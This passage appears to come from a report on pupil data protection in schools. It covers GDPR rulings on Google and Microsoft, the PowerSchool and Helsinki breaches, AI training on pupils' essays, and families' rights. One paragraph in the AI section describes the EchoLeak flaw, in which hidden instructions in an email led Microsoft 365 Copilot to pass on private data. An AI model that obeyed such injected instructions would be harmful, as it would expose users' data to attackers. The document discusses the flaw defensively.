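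The regulator said the municipalities could have avoided the affair by assessing the products before buying them. This is legally correct, because a controller may not buy a product if it cannot find out what happens to the data. But KL, dozens of municipalities and Google took about nine months to produce a full description, and a single municipality could hardly have done so alone. Norway has a similar problem. Its regulator, also called Datatilsynet, checked 50 municipalities in 2025 and found that schools had started using hundreds of digital tools without adequately assessing them.

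Iceland's regulator reached a similar conclusion about Google Workspace for Education after investigating the country's five largest municipalities. It fined Reykjavík ISK 2 million, according to the EDPB's *Icelandic SA*, and Kópavogur €19,907, according to a separate EDPB summary. Google had processed pupils' data for its own purposes as well as on Kópavogur's instructions, and the municipality could not show that this was compatible with providing education. As in Denmark, the regulator acted against the municipalities, not Google.

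### Microsoft in Austria

In October 2025 Austria's regulator ruled against the supplier itself, deciding that Microsoft had breached a pupil's right of access to her data and had to explain how it used the data for its own purposes. When the pupil asked to see her data, Microsoft referred her to her school, which could tell her little because it did not hold the information. Her case was one of two complaints about Microsoft 365 Education that noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed in June 2024.

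The second complaint was about tracking. In January 2026 the regulator found that Microsoft had placed cookies on a pupil's device without valid consent, and gave the company four weeks to stop. According to Microsoft's documentation, such cookies are used to analyse behaviour, collect browser data and serve advertising. After the first ruling, Microsoft had maintained that the product met all required data protection standards and that schools could keep using it.

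The Austrian approach is more useful to families than the Danish one in one respect, because they can use the right of access against the supplier as well as the school. A school cannot disclose logs it has never seen, so a right of access that works only against the school is of little use for a cloud product. But each Austrian ruling began with one pupil's complaint, whereas the Danish orders changed the terms for 53 municipalities at once.

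### Negotiating together in the Netherlands

Dutch schools reached a similar result by negotiating as a group. SIVON, a purchasing cooperative for schools, and SURF, its counterpart in higher education, took part in a joint assessment of Google Workspace for Education. The assessment found high risks, partly because Google acted as a controller for data about how people used the service. In 2021 the Dutch regulator warned that schools might have to stop using the product, and Google then agreed to better terms that made it a processor for much of that data.

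SURF has since dealt with Microsoft in the same way. In December 2024 it advised its members against using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. It softened that advice in 2025 after Microsoft made changes.

Together the schools had specialists who could test what data the software sent, and they could credibly threaten to leave all at once. But the gains do not automatically extend to other countries. Two years after the Dutch deal, Google was still a controller for service data in Danish schools.

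### The agreement between Microsoft and American teachers

In the United States, a teachers' union has tried to obtain by contract some of what the GDPR requires by law. On 7 September 2026, Microsoft signed an agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre set up by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). The academy was negotiating with one of its own funders, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic support it in a $23 million partnership. Several promises in the full text, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (National Academy for AI Instruction, 2026), have important limits.

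| Promise | Limit |
|---|---|
| No training of AI models on data from students, teachers or schools, even without names | Microsoft may use the data to develop safety features, such as detecting self-harm risk |
| No use of that data for product development | De-identified "telemetry" about how people use the tools may serve product improvements, though not the training of generative models |
| Protection in AI products made for education | General-purpose products are excluded, even if schools use them |
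| A district can end its contract over a serious uncorrected breach and seek damages | Only if it has added the terms to its own contract |
| The standard runs for two years and is renewable | Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, but the training ban continues |

The product definition may be the largest gap. If a teacher uses a general office assistant to summarise notes on a pupil, the agreement probably does not apply, even though the data are the same as in an educational tool. The telemetry exception also matters given the Danish case, because product improvement is one of the purposes for which the municipalities had no legal ground. Microsoft's exception covers only data that cannot reasonably identify anyone, so its effect depends on how well the company removes identifying details.

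Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the standard would apply from 1 November to all schools with which the company has contracts, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). But under the standard's text, a district has to ask for the terms first, so a district that does not ask seems to have no right it could enforce in court. K-12 Dive reports that districts can add the terms to current contracts without renegotiating.

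For districts that opt in, this is much stronger than a voluntary pledge. Fortune (2026) notes that the lack of such remedies was among the main reasons more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called in April for a moratorium on AI in schools. But Google, the dominant supplier of technology to American schools, had not said by mid-September whether it would offer similar protection. OpenAI and Anthropic were still in talks. Josh Golin of the online safety group Fairplay told ABC News that he worried schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use a tool, even though the agreement does not settle whether AI belongs in classrooms.

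The agreement covers only educational institutions in the United States. European schools already have some of the same protections under Article 28 of the GDPR, including control over deletion and sub-processors. The agreement goes further than the GDPR by explicitly banning the supplier from training on pupil data even after removing the names. A Dutch or Danish purchasing body could reasonably ask Microsoft for the same clause.

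### What education technology firms disclose

Google and Microsoft have lawyers who can answer a regulator, but schools also buy from hundreds of smaller firms. *We'll Fix It Later* (Nair and Greenstadt, 2026), a New York University study, examined how such firms treat privacy by interviewing 12 people who work in or with education technology and checking the published policies of 48 platforms.

Interviewees recognised that privacy was important but described putting it off until after the pilot, the next round of growth or the launch. A former start-up founder said the company had planned to add security once its pilots were running. Firms left protection to their cloud providers, and schools relied on the firms' documents. Users complained about confusing menus but rarely about privacy, so people inside the companies felt little pressure to address it.

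For the policy check, two people scored each platform from 0 to 2 on five topics. A third of the platforms (16 of 48) had visible AI features but disclosed nothing meaningful about AI. On accountability and breaches, only 19% got full marks, which required a named contact, a timeline and a security standard. Another 73% got the middle score, typically for giving a general contact address or claiming "industry-standard" security without details. By contrast, 79% did well at describing which data they collected.

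The study has limits. The 12 people interviewed, out of about 100 approached, included two interns, a teacher and a tutor, but nobody from a large commercial platform. Their answers can suggest why firms postpone privacy work but not how many do. The researchers also counted only documents within one or two clicks of the homepage, so a low score may reflect a badly organised website. Most importantly for European schools, the platforms came from the US and Indian markets, apart from three AI tools that the study did not assign to a country.

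One result probably does carry over. Platforms for American schools did better than the others on children's consent, which US law regulates directly, but no better on AI or accountability. Nair and Greenstadt conclude that firms improve where a rule is specific and enforceable. If so, a school will learn more by asking which company runs the product's language model and whether that company keeps pupils' essays than by asking whether the product complies with the GDPR.

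### Staff and general chatbots

These contracts give no protection if a teacher pastes a pupil's file into a personal chatbot account. The school then has no Article 28 contract with the provider and no say over deletion, and it may not know the disclosure happened. The school is still responsible for it because the teacher was doing the school's work.

Evidence on how often this happens in the UK is indirect. In autumn 2024 the law firm Browne Jacobson surveyed more than 200 leaders of schools and academy trusts. Headteacher Update reports that half of them used AI in their own work and that they named ChatGPT most often. Most users relied on general tools, and a minority used products made for UK education. The firm inferred that schools were putting personal data into these tools, because the uses leaders listed included assessment, feedback and parents' complaints.

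The inference is plausible, because it is hard to get help with a complaint without describing it. But the survey did not measure what people typed in, and some schools may have used business accounts with proper contracts. The June 2026 YouGov poll does not settle this for pupil reports either.

A tool designed for teachers does not remove the problem either. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in summer 2026 with a promise not to train its models on what teachers entered. In August the company clarified that teachers who upload student work might still break the US law on education records unless their district has approved it. In Europe, too, a promise about training covers only one use of the data, and the school still needs a contract and a lawful basis for the upload itself.

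If a school only bans chatbots, its teachers still have just as many reports to write. The school would probably do better to provide one approved tool under a proper contract and tell staff which records they must never enter, such as safeguarding notes.

### When pupils' work may train an AI model

Suppose Lena's school asks the maker of its marking tool to adjust the tool using 200 old essays and the marks its teachers gave them. If the adjusted version serves only that school, the supplier can remain a processor, because it is following the school's instructions. The school could rely on public task as its legal basis if the adjustment is necessary for reliable marking. It would have to test whether the tool's marks come closer to the teachers'. It should also ask how the supplier would remove an essay later, since deleting the file does not remove what the model has learned from it.

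If the supplier wants to use the same essays to improve the product it sells to everyone, it is the controller for that use and would usually rely on legitimate interest. The school also needs a legal ground for passing the essays on, and by the Danish regulator's reasoning, a general school law will rarely provide one. Consent is more realistic here than for marking itself, because the tool can mark a pupil's essay equally well whether or not it becomes training data, so she loses nothing by refusing. But the school would have to ask without pressure, and families could not easily withdraw the essay after training.

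Essays about illness or faith add a further difficulty because they can contain special category data. Article 9 does not include legitimate interest among its conditions for processing such data, so a company that trains on it needs another condition, such as explicit consent. Some essays in a collection of 50,000 will certainly contain such data, and the company would have to find and remove them.

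Suppliers often propose to anonymise pupils' work. Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but removing names is seldom enough to make text anonymous. In an example from Sparks, a pupil's essay describes a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of dyslexia. Another teacher asks the AI tool for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce straight after a trip to Maine. Together the two texts could identify the child, the disability and the divorce. No study has yet tested this with pupils' data, but research on other kinds of anonymised data shows that current models can often re-identify people from such clues. Invented essays are safer training material, provided nobody generates them from real ones.

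### The fight over the Digital Omnibus

The lawful basis for AI training may soon change. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. The proposed safeguards included an exception to protect children, a duty to minimise the data and a right to object.

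A Council draft leaked in September 2026 kept the legal basis, in a new Article 88bis, but dropped those safeguards, according to ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, called on governments to reject the draft. It argued that the article would presume AI development to be valuable to society, which would put pupils and staff at a disadvantage whenever a company weighs its interests against theirs. It also expects the change to let technology companies use school data far beyond the purpose schools collected them for.

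Supporters of the change want legal certainty. The European Data Protection Board had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify the development of AI models in some cases, so supporters think the article mainly writes existing law into the GDPR and keeps companies from getting different answers in different countries. They also argue that a marking tool trained without any essays by Danish twelve-year-olds will probably judge their writing less well, and that schools in small language areas would suffer most.

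ETUCE's prediction about school data goes too far. Legitimate interest would give the supplier a basis for its own use, but it would not release a processor from the school's instructions or give a state school a ground for handing over the essays. The general rules on data minimisation would still apply, as would the existing clause that gives children's interests special weight in the balancing test, which ETUCE acknowledges. ETUCE's concern is stronger where a company collects data directly from pupils as a controller, as Google did with its browser in Denmark. The school's instructions offer no protection in that case, and an explicit exception for children would matter.

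The member states agreed their position in October 2026, a month after ETUCE's statement, so the leaked wording may not match what they adopted. Until they settle the final text with the European Parliament, a school can protect its pupils' essays with a contract that bans training AI on pupil data, including data without names.

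## Breaches of school record systems

In December 2024, someone used a stolen login to copy the records of millions of pupils from PowerSchool, a US company whose student information system is widely used in North America. Contracts that limit how suppliers use pupil data do not prevent this kind of theft. The GDPR requires schools and their suppliers to guard against such attacks and to report breaches that put people at risk.

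### Security and notification duties

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to use security measures that suit the risk, given the available technology, its cost and the harm a breach could do. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data and regular testing. It does not require perfect security, so a breach does not by itself prove that a school broke the law.

Breaches include accidental losses of data as well as attacks. A teacher who emails a counsellor's note to the wrong parent, for example, has caused a breach. The school's duties after a breach depend on the risk to the people concerned.

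| Risk | Example | The school's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | A member of staff loses an encrypted laptop, and the school has a backup | Record the breach |
| Some risk | A list of marks goes to the wrong parent | Also report it to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible |
| High risk | A stranger copies health notes and home addresses | Also tell the families without undue delay |

The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the school becomes aware of the breach. A school that does not yet know the full scale can report what it knows and add the rest later. Under Article 34, it does not have to tell families if encryption makes the stolen data unreadable or if the school has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it must make a public announcement instead.

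When a breach happens at a supplier, the supplier must tell the school without undue delay, and the school reports to the regulator and the families. Under European Data Protection Board guidance, the 72-hour deadline for reporting to the regulator starts when the supplier informs the school. The GDPR sets the supplier no deadline in hours, so the contract should set one, such as 24 hours. The supplier can file the report for the schools it serves if they agree, but the schools remain responsible.

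The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the limit to 96 hours and require a report to the regulator only if the risk is high.

### How one login opened thousands of records

The fullest accounts of the PowerSchool breach are Ontario IPC's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025) and Alberta OIPC's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), both by provincial privacy commissioners. Canadian law differs from the GDPR, but both hold schools responsible for data that a supplier handles for them.

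The stolen login belonged to a subcontractor who provided technical support. PowerSchool's investigators could not find out how the intruder got it. The login gave access to the company's support portal, which did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Support staff could use the portal to enter individual schools' record systems for maintenance. The intruder entered the same way and used a script to copy the tables of pupils and teachers from one system after another.

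The attack on PowerSchool lasted from 19 to 28 December, when the company received a ransom demand and discovered the breach. Someone had already used the attacker's login in August and September, but PowerSchool had not kept its logs long enough to show whether that person also reached pupils' records.

The number of people affected worldwide is uncertain. The extortion threats mentioned more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, and the Alberta OIPC cites news reports of at least 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers. But PowerSchool advertised at the time that it served over 60 million students, and it says some customers lost no data. The Canadian figures are firmer, at about 5.2 million people, including 3.86 million in Ontario and over 700,000 in Alberta.

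The stolen data varied between schools. They included names, birth dates, home addresses, allergies, medical conditions, custody alerts and discipline notes. Some Ontario records also held health card numbers, social insurance numbers, the names of people allowed to collect a child, and locker combinations.

PowerSchool disputed that the data were highly sensitive, arguing that schools mostly left the medical field empty or wrote "none". One Alberta body had 593,517 student records, of which 105,884 had an entry in that field. This is compatible with PowerSchool's claim, since many of those entries may have said "none". But even a short note such as "peanut allergy" is health data, and Alberta's commissioner rightly judged the records by what they revealed in combination.

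### Ransom, extortion and prison

PowerSchool paid a ransom of an undisclosed amount, and the attackers showed it a video of the data being deleted. On 4 May 2025, school boards including Toronto and Peel received emails demanding money for the same data. PowerSchool learned that a member of the group had acted on their own. A video of a deletion cannot prove that no other copies exist. The Ontario IPC advises schools to assume that criminals still have stolen data, whatever they promise.

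Matthew Lane, a student at a Massachusetts university and one of the attackers, pleaded guilty in June 2025 (*PowerSchool hacker pleads guilty, released on personal recognizance bond*, 2025). *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes a ransom demand of about $2.85 million and pupil data sent to a server Lane had leased in Ukraine. On 14 October a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution, covering this case and the extortion of a telecommunications company. The court documents did not name PowerSchool, but the company confirmed to Global News (2025) that Lane was behind its breach.

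### What the commissioners expected of schools

The Ontario and Alberta commissioners both found that the schools had failed in their own duty to protect the data. Ontario's investigation covered 20 school boards and the education ministry, and Alberta's covered 33 educational bodies. The commissioners made recommendations but imposed no fines.

PowerSchool told its customers about the breach on 7 January 2025, ten days after discovering it, although many contracts required notice within 24, 48 or 72 hours. It argued that it first had to confirm whose data the intruder had taken. The Alberta OIPC accepted that such checks take time, but found that the contract's 72-hour limit started when PowerSchool discovered that an outsider had gained access. A supplier that waited ten days would also struggle to argue under the GDPR that it had notified its customers without undue delay.

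Several Ontario boards made the breach worse by collecting or keeping too much personal data. Most of the boards asked about health card, social insurance and insurance policy numbers admitted they had no authority to collect them. Some of Peel's stolen records dated back to 1965, so the victims included people near retirement age. A retention schedule would have protected many of them if the board had also applied it to the supplier's copy.

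A school division in Alberta ended its PowerSchool contract in 2021 and asked the company in July 2022 to delete the division's data and take the system offline. PowerSchool confirmed that it had shut the system down. In January 2025 the division discovered that the system was still running and that the intruder had taken its records. A school that leaves a supplier should therefore get written proof of deletion and check that its old logins no longer work.

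The boards had also relied on contracts without checking whether PowerSchool kept to them. One Ontario agreement dated from 2011, and most boards had no formal system for monitoring the company. Most contracts entitled the boards to see audit reports, but when the investigator asked for recent ones, the boards could not get them from PowerSchool until the regulator intervened. The reports would have helped only a board careful enough to notice that the main security audit and the penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, had both left out the support portal.

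The commissioners heard conflicting accounts of who had left the maintenance access open. PowerSchool said that it was normally off and that the affected customers had switched it on. Alberta's commissioner considered this highly unlikely, partly because so many systems were open at once. Some bodies that ran PowerSchool on their own servers had not known about this access, because their staff normally approved each support session. The schools share more of the blame if PowerSchool's account is right, but a setting that lets outsiders in indefinitely is poor design whoever switched it on. PowerSchool has since removed the setting.

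### Hungary's national system and Helsinki's own network

Every public school in Hungary must use the KRÉTA system, which holds marks, absences and other records. Bolcsó (2022) reports in *The development company tried to hush up the hacking of KÉRETA* that an attacker breached the developer in September 2022 by phishing, which means using a fake message to trick someone into giving access. The attacker could reach almost all of the system's data, as well as the company's source code and internal messages.

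Dissent (2022), in *Hu*, reported that the system was believed to hold data on more than 720,000 pupils aged 6 to 18. The hackers leaked source code, chats and emails, but said they would not publish pupils' details. The figure therefore refers to pupils whose data the attack exposed, not to published records.

The public learned of the attack from the press in November, and Bolcsó accused the company of trying to cover it up. A supplier's silence is especially harmful under the GDPR because schools cannot report a breach or warn families until they know about it. Hungary's data protection authority later fined the developer. Regulators can fine suppliers because Article 32 applies directly to processors, so schools may not be the only ones held responsible for a supplier's poor security.

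In Helsinki the attacker broke into the city's own network. The city's education division discovered the breach on 30 April 2024. According to Finland's cyber security centre, NCSC-FI (2024), the attacker had exploited a vulnerability in a remote access server, which lets staff connect from elsewhere. Rankiteo's *Investigation of 2024 Helsinki data breach*, a summary of the official investigation, describes the server as improperly maintained and reports the theft of about two terabytes of data, including an estimated 750,000 documents.

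The known scale of the Helsinki breach grew as the investigation went on. RIKU's *Data Breach in the City of Helsinki’s Education and Training Sector System* (2024) gave an early estimate of over 80,000 students, plus their guardians and all city employees. The city later warned that the attacker might have data on everyone of compulsory school age in Helsinki. The City of Helsinki's *Investigation into Helsinki Education Division data breach proceeds* (2024) lists personal identity numbers, addresses and files from the division's network drives. Such drives are a common weak point in retention because files stay on them long after they are needed unless somebody remembers to delete them.

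Helsinki made its first announcement on 2 May, two days after the breach was discovered, and later published a notice for everyone who might be affected. The GDPR's staged reporting should work this way, although the first announcement mentioned only usernames and email addresses. The regulator could not fine the city because Finnish law at the time exempted municipalities from GDPR fines.

### What harm is documented

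The PowerSchool breach led to renewed extortion and months of work for schools, but by November 2025 the Ontario IPC had seen no evidence that anyone had published or sold the data on the dark web. The City of Helsinki's *Safety Investigation Authority of Finland finishes investigation report on Helsinki data breach* also mentions no reports of misuse.

The more serious harms have not been reported but remain possible. A criminal could open accounts in a pupil's name, or a violent parent could find a child whose address the school had kept secret. The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because someone who suffers identity fraud at 19 can rarely trace it to a school database that leaked when they were 11. Schools have to act before harm appears, because they cannot take leaked data back.

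### One large system or thousands of small ones

In all three cases, a weakness in remote access or login security exposed a large store of records. The PowerSchool and KRÉTA breaches seem to be a reason to split pupil data among many small systems, so that one mistake cannot expose the data of a whole country's pupils.

The best argument against relying on small systems is that they are often badly defended. A primary school has nobody to watch its network at night, whereas a large supplier can afford a security team. More than half of US schools and districts had a cybersecurity incident in the past year, according to Merod (2026). Running PowerSchool on their own servers did not protect school boards in Ontario and Alberta, because the supplier's support staff could also access those servers.

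Storing pupils' records centrally can reduce the average number of pupils affected by breaches but make the largest breaches worse. Suppose 1,000 schools with 1,000 pupils each run their own systems, and each system has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. If a breach exposes every pupil in the school, an average of 50,000 pupils are affected each year. With one central system that has a 1% chance of a breach, the average falls to 10,000, but a single breach exposes all one million pupils. A larger store also attracts more capable attackers, so its chance of a breach may be higher than 1%.

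Recent American cases suggest that large suppliers remain vulnerable. Hackers took data on over three million school staff and students from the software company Frontline Education in August 2026, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach*. They got in through a flaw in another company's software, according to Arghire (2026) in *Frontline Education Data Breach Impacts Over 1.3 Million*. Blume, Khouri and Kaleem (2026) describe a theft from the company that runs California's compulsory tests in *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach*.

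A central system can restrict how much a single login can open. After the breach, PowerSchool required its staff to give a second proof of identity and limited how many schools' systems one user can enter in 24 hours. If that limit had been in place from the start, the same stolen login would have exposed far fewer pupils. A large supplier can also make such changes for all its customers at once.

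Alberta bodies told the commissioner that they could not check such precautions themselves because they lacked the skills and legal power to inspect an international company. She recommended that the province consider buying technology on their behalf and paying for experts to evaluate it. But central purchasing is not enough by itself. In Newfoundland and Labrador, where the education department was responsible for the data, the breach also reached far beyond current pupils and teachers, according to Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026).

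### What AI assistants add

None of these breaches depended on an AI tool, but AI assistants can make a similar theft easier. If an assistant can search a school's whole record system, a thief who steals the login of a staff member who uses it doesn't have to work out where the school keeps its sensitive notes. The thief can ask for every pupil with a custody dispute and get a list in seconds.

An attacker may not need a login. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a user's emails and files. Hidden instructions in an incoming email could make Copilot pass on private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. A school office is exposed to this kind of attack because it has to accept emails and attachments from strangers.

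AI tools also create copies of pupil data in chat histories, logs and search indexes. If Lena's school deletes a counsellor's note from her record, the assistant's search index may still contain the text.

The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. A former engineer at the chatbot's maker, AllHere, alleged to the education news site The 74 that the tool shared copies of pupils' data with outside companies that did not need it, against the district's rules. If true, this was careless handling by a supplier rather than theft by hackers.

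A school can reduce these risks by giving the assistant only the access of the person using it. Someone who stole a maths teacher's password then couldn't use the assistant to read counsellors' notes. The school should also keep safeguarding files out of the assistant's index and delete its chat histories after a short period.

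## Pupils' and parents' rights, and what regulators can impose

A school has to contact families after a serious data breach. In most other disputes over pupil data, the family has to raise the issue, using the rights the GDPR gives people whose data an organisation holds.

Suppose Lena comes late on nine days and signs in at the office, but a software fault leaves her marked absent. She actually missed 20 days, mostly because of migraines, and has failed two subjects. With the weights invented for the dropout model above, 20 days of absence would put her risk at 20%, but the 29 days on record put it at 34%. The school gives the counsellor a list of everyone above 30%, which includes Lena. The school keeps the register under a legal obligation and calculates the score as part of its public task, so her parents have different rights over each.

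### Finding out what the school holds

Article 13 requires the school to explain how it will use personal data when it collects the data, even if nobody asks. If the school later adds a new purpose, such as scoring, it must tell families before using the data that way. It can leave out only what they already know. Lena's parents should therefore have learned about the model from a privacy notice rather than from the counsellor.

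For the other rights, the family sends a request and the school must answer within one month, free of charge. It can take two more months over a complex request if it explains the delay within the first month. The deadline does not pause for the summer holidays. If the school refuses a request, it must say so within a month, give its reasons and tell the family that they can go to the regulator or a court.

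If Lena's parents make an access request, the school has to give them a copy of the absence marks and the score, and tell them who received the data and how long it will keep them. It has to search the prediction tool as well as the student information system. In September 2026, the highest Dutch administrative court faulted a minister for searching too narrowly. Two people had asked whether they were on the tax authority's blacklists, and the minister had not searched a "data vault" and other shielded systems, according to Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026). A supplier that uses the data for its own purposes also has to answer access requests, as Microsoft did in Austria.

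The school may black out details about other pupils and refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In a German case that reached the CJEU, a controller refused someone's first request because the person seemed to provoke infringements systematically to claim compensation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The court's ruling protects controllers against abusive requests, according to ZTFR's *Privacy Newsletter May 2026* (2026). Parents who ask once why their daughter is on a list are not making an abusive request of this kind.

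### Correction, erasure and objection

Correction would help Lena most. The school must correct inaccurate data without undue delay, and the office's sign-in sheet is good evidence that she was there. While the school checks, her parents can require it to stop using the disputed marks, so the counsellor should not act on the flag. After correcting them, the school must recalculate the score and tell everyone who received the wrong marks, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In England, the original mark stays visible in the register beside the new one, with the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it.

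If the school still believes Lena was absent, it can refuse to correct the record, and her parents can ask to add a statement to her file. They will also struggle to prove that a score of 20% is inaccurate, because it is only an estimate, so they need a different right to have it removed.

The right to erasure, also called "the right to be forgotten", is limited in schools. It does not apply where the school needs the data for a legal obligation or a public task, so the pupil's parents cannot have the register erased. But the exception covers only data that the school needs, and the school is unlikely to need a score based on nine days of wrong data. The school must also erase the score if it never had a lawful basis for calculating it.

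An Advocate General, who advises the CJEU's judges before they decide, concluded that striking through an entry does not erase it. The case concerns a man's baptism record in the Diocese of Ghent (Rijo, 2026, *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*). If the judges agree, a setting that greys out Lena's old flag but leaves it legible would probably not count as erasure either.

Lena's parents can object to the score but not to the register, because the right to object covers processing based on public task or legitimate interest, but not on legal obligation. They must give reasons specific to her situation, for example that a doctor is treating her for migraines and the model cannot distinguish the resulting absences from truancy. The school must then stop scoring her unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, and it must suspend the scoring while it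 decides. If the objection succeeds, it must erase the score. This right is underrated, because it applies even when the data are correct and the school has a valid legal basis.

If the flag leads to an automated decision with serious effects, Lena also has the same rights to human review and an explanation as she would for an automated grade.

### Complaint and compensation

A family can complain to the regulator at any time, free of charge, though the school's data protection officer may settle the matter faster. In the UK, schools have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days since June 2026. If the regulator has reported no progress or result after three months, the family can take it to court. The regulator also should not refuse a complaint because a court is already considering the same issue, according to a non-binding opinion summarised in MLex's *Austrian data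 watchdog receives EU court opinion* (2025).

Regulators cannot award compensation under the GDPR, so Lena's parents would have to show a court that the school broke the law and that the breach caused damage. The damage can be financial, such as half a day's pay lost to a meeting about her attendance, or non-material, such as distress. The CJEU held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The school is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In Spain, the education authority may have to pay jointly with the school, according to a notice on mobile devices from CPEE Cruz de Mayo, a special school. For nine wrongly recorded absences that the school corrects within a week, the cost of suing would almost certainly exceed the award.

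### Parent or child

All these rights belong to Lena, even when her parents exercise them for her. The GDPR does not set an age at which she can exercise them herself. In Spain, parents can act for children under 14. UK law has no single age. In Scotland, it presumes that a child of 12 or older is mature enough to use the rights herself, while schools in England have to judge each pupil individually. At 13, Lena could send her own request in Scotland, but in Spain her parents might have to send it for her.

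The distinction matters when parent and child disagree. If Lena's father asks for the counsellor's note about the separation, the school has to consider whether she agrees and whether disclosure could harm her. English law also gives parents their own right to see the educational record within 15 school days, but only at local authority-maintained schools, not at academies.

The law firm ECIJA says that pupils over 14 in Spain could also be fined for spreading other people's data, for example in a video, and that their parents would be jointly liable. Spanish law exempts public administrations from such fines, so a state school that leaks the same video faces none.

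### The Spanish guide of November 2026

Spain's regulator, the AEPD (2026), published a guide for schools on 30 November that answers more than 110 questions. It replaces advice from 2018 and adds a section on AI. The regulator treats emotion recognition and discriminatory profiling as prohibited. It treats predicting academic performance as restricted, so a school would have to put extra safeguards in place first.

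Under the guide, teachers also may not enter pupils' names, email addresses or assessment results into freely available AI tools without the controller's authorisation or a proper legal basis, even through a personal account. They may use the tools to make general teaching materials. Chiappe (2026), in *Spanish data protection agency bans teachers from checking pupils' mobile phones*, quotes the regulator as requiring that human oversight of AI assessments "must be genuine", which rules out simply accepting the tool's proposal.

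According to *Prohíben a los profesores utilizar la IA para revisar los móviles* (Vila Camino, 2026), staff may not check pupils' phones or social media unless there is a threat to another pupil, such as sexting, grooming or harassment. Staff may then look at profiles and group chats without consent, but only under a protocol that the school already has. Teachers also may not open pupils' private conversations with AI, even in an account that the school provides. The regulator considers systematic and indiscriminate reading disproportionate. It allows schools to use information obtained in a bullying case only to protect the pupil, never for discipline.

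The ban on disciplinary use will frustrate some head teachers. If a chat shows that one pupil threatened another, the school can separate them but needs other evidence to punish anyone. There is a good reason for the ban, though, since a school that could use whatever it found would be tempted to search for misconduct and call it protection. The position on chatbots is harder to apply. A pupil may tell a chatbot about self-harm but tell no adult, and a school that never reads the chats will not find out. The regulator objects to "systematic" reading, which seems to leave room for a targeted check when there is a specific reason for concern. The guide is not legislation, but it shows schools how the authority that would handle a complaint interprets the law.

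### From a warning to a fine

Article 58 gives regulators a range of powers, most of which have already come up in school cases.

| Power | When it applies | School example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A planned use would probably break the law | Danish municipalities and Google's sub-processors, 2026 |
| Reprimand | A use has broken the law | Chelmer Valley's canteen cameras, 2024 |
| Order | The controller must change or erase something, or answer a request | Helsingør's duty to map its data flows, 2022 |
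| Ban | A use must stop, for a time or for good | Helsingør's Chromebooks, 2022 |
| Fine | Alone or on top of the others | Skellefteå's attendance cameras, 2019 |

A regulator can combine these powers and can order a school to erase unlawfully processed data even if no family has asked. It can also decide that no sanction is necessary in the circumstances (Wery, 2024, *L'autorité de contrôle est-elle obligée de sanctionner une violation du RGPD ?*). If Lena's school had already repaired the software and corrected her marks, a complaint might well end without a sanction.

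Fines for the most serious breaches are generally limited to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Article 83(7) lets each country decide whether regulators may fine public authorities and bodies, and how much. It affects only fines, so regulators can still impose an order or a ban on an exempt public school.

Sweden caps fines on public authorities at SEK 10 million, which IMY put at about €1 million, or a twentieth of the general limit. Skellefteå paid 2% of the cap. Belgium exempts public authorities from fines, except for public bodies that sell goods or services on a market.

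The UK does not exempt public bodies from fines, and the ICO fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 in 2024. But since June 2022 it has mostly fined public bodies only in the worst cases and reprimanded them in others, as it did the Department for Education. Its 2026 strategy emphasises prevention and early intervention, and makes children's data in education technology one of four priorities, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026). Schools will probably face more scrutiny, but not necessarily more fines.

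### A pupil survey and a €1,000 fine

Belgium's exemption raises the question of which schools count as public. Case C-458/25, now before the CJEU, involves a school in the Zuid-Kempen group, run by a private non-profit association with public subsidies. The school surveyed pupils about their well-being through a digital platform. In July 2019 a father complained that it had not told parents beforehand or asked for their consent, had collected more data than necessary and had not assessed the risks.

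In June 2020 the Belgian regulator found four infringements, according to *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view* (Rijo, 2026). The association had no valid lawful basis, broke the rule on children's consent to online services, collected too much data and did not inform families properly. The regulator did not list the missing risk assessment as an infringement. It ordered the association to comply and fined it €2,000.

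The Market Court in Brussels, which hears appeals against the regulator, sent the decision back because it did not deal adequately with the exemption. In March 2021 the regulator imposed a new fine of €1,000, reasoning that a subsidised school is a public authority under Belgian law but not under Article 83(7). The Market Court annulled that fine, Belgium's Court of Cassation overturned the annulment, and in February 2024 the Market Court annulled the fine again. After a second appeal, the Court of Cassation asked the CJEU, in essence, whether Belgium can extend its exemption to an association of this kind.

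On 10 September 2026, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona advised that national law may exempt public bodies but not a private association, which does not become a public body by running schools with public money. The judges need not follow his opinion, and they had not published a judgment by early December 2026, about seven years after pupils answered the survey.

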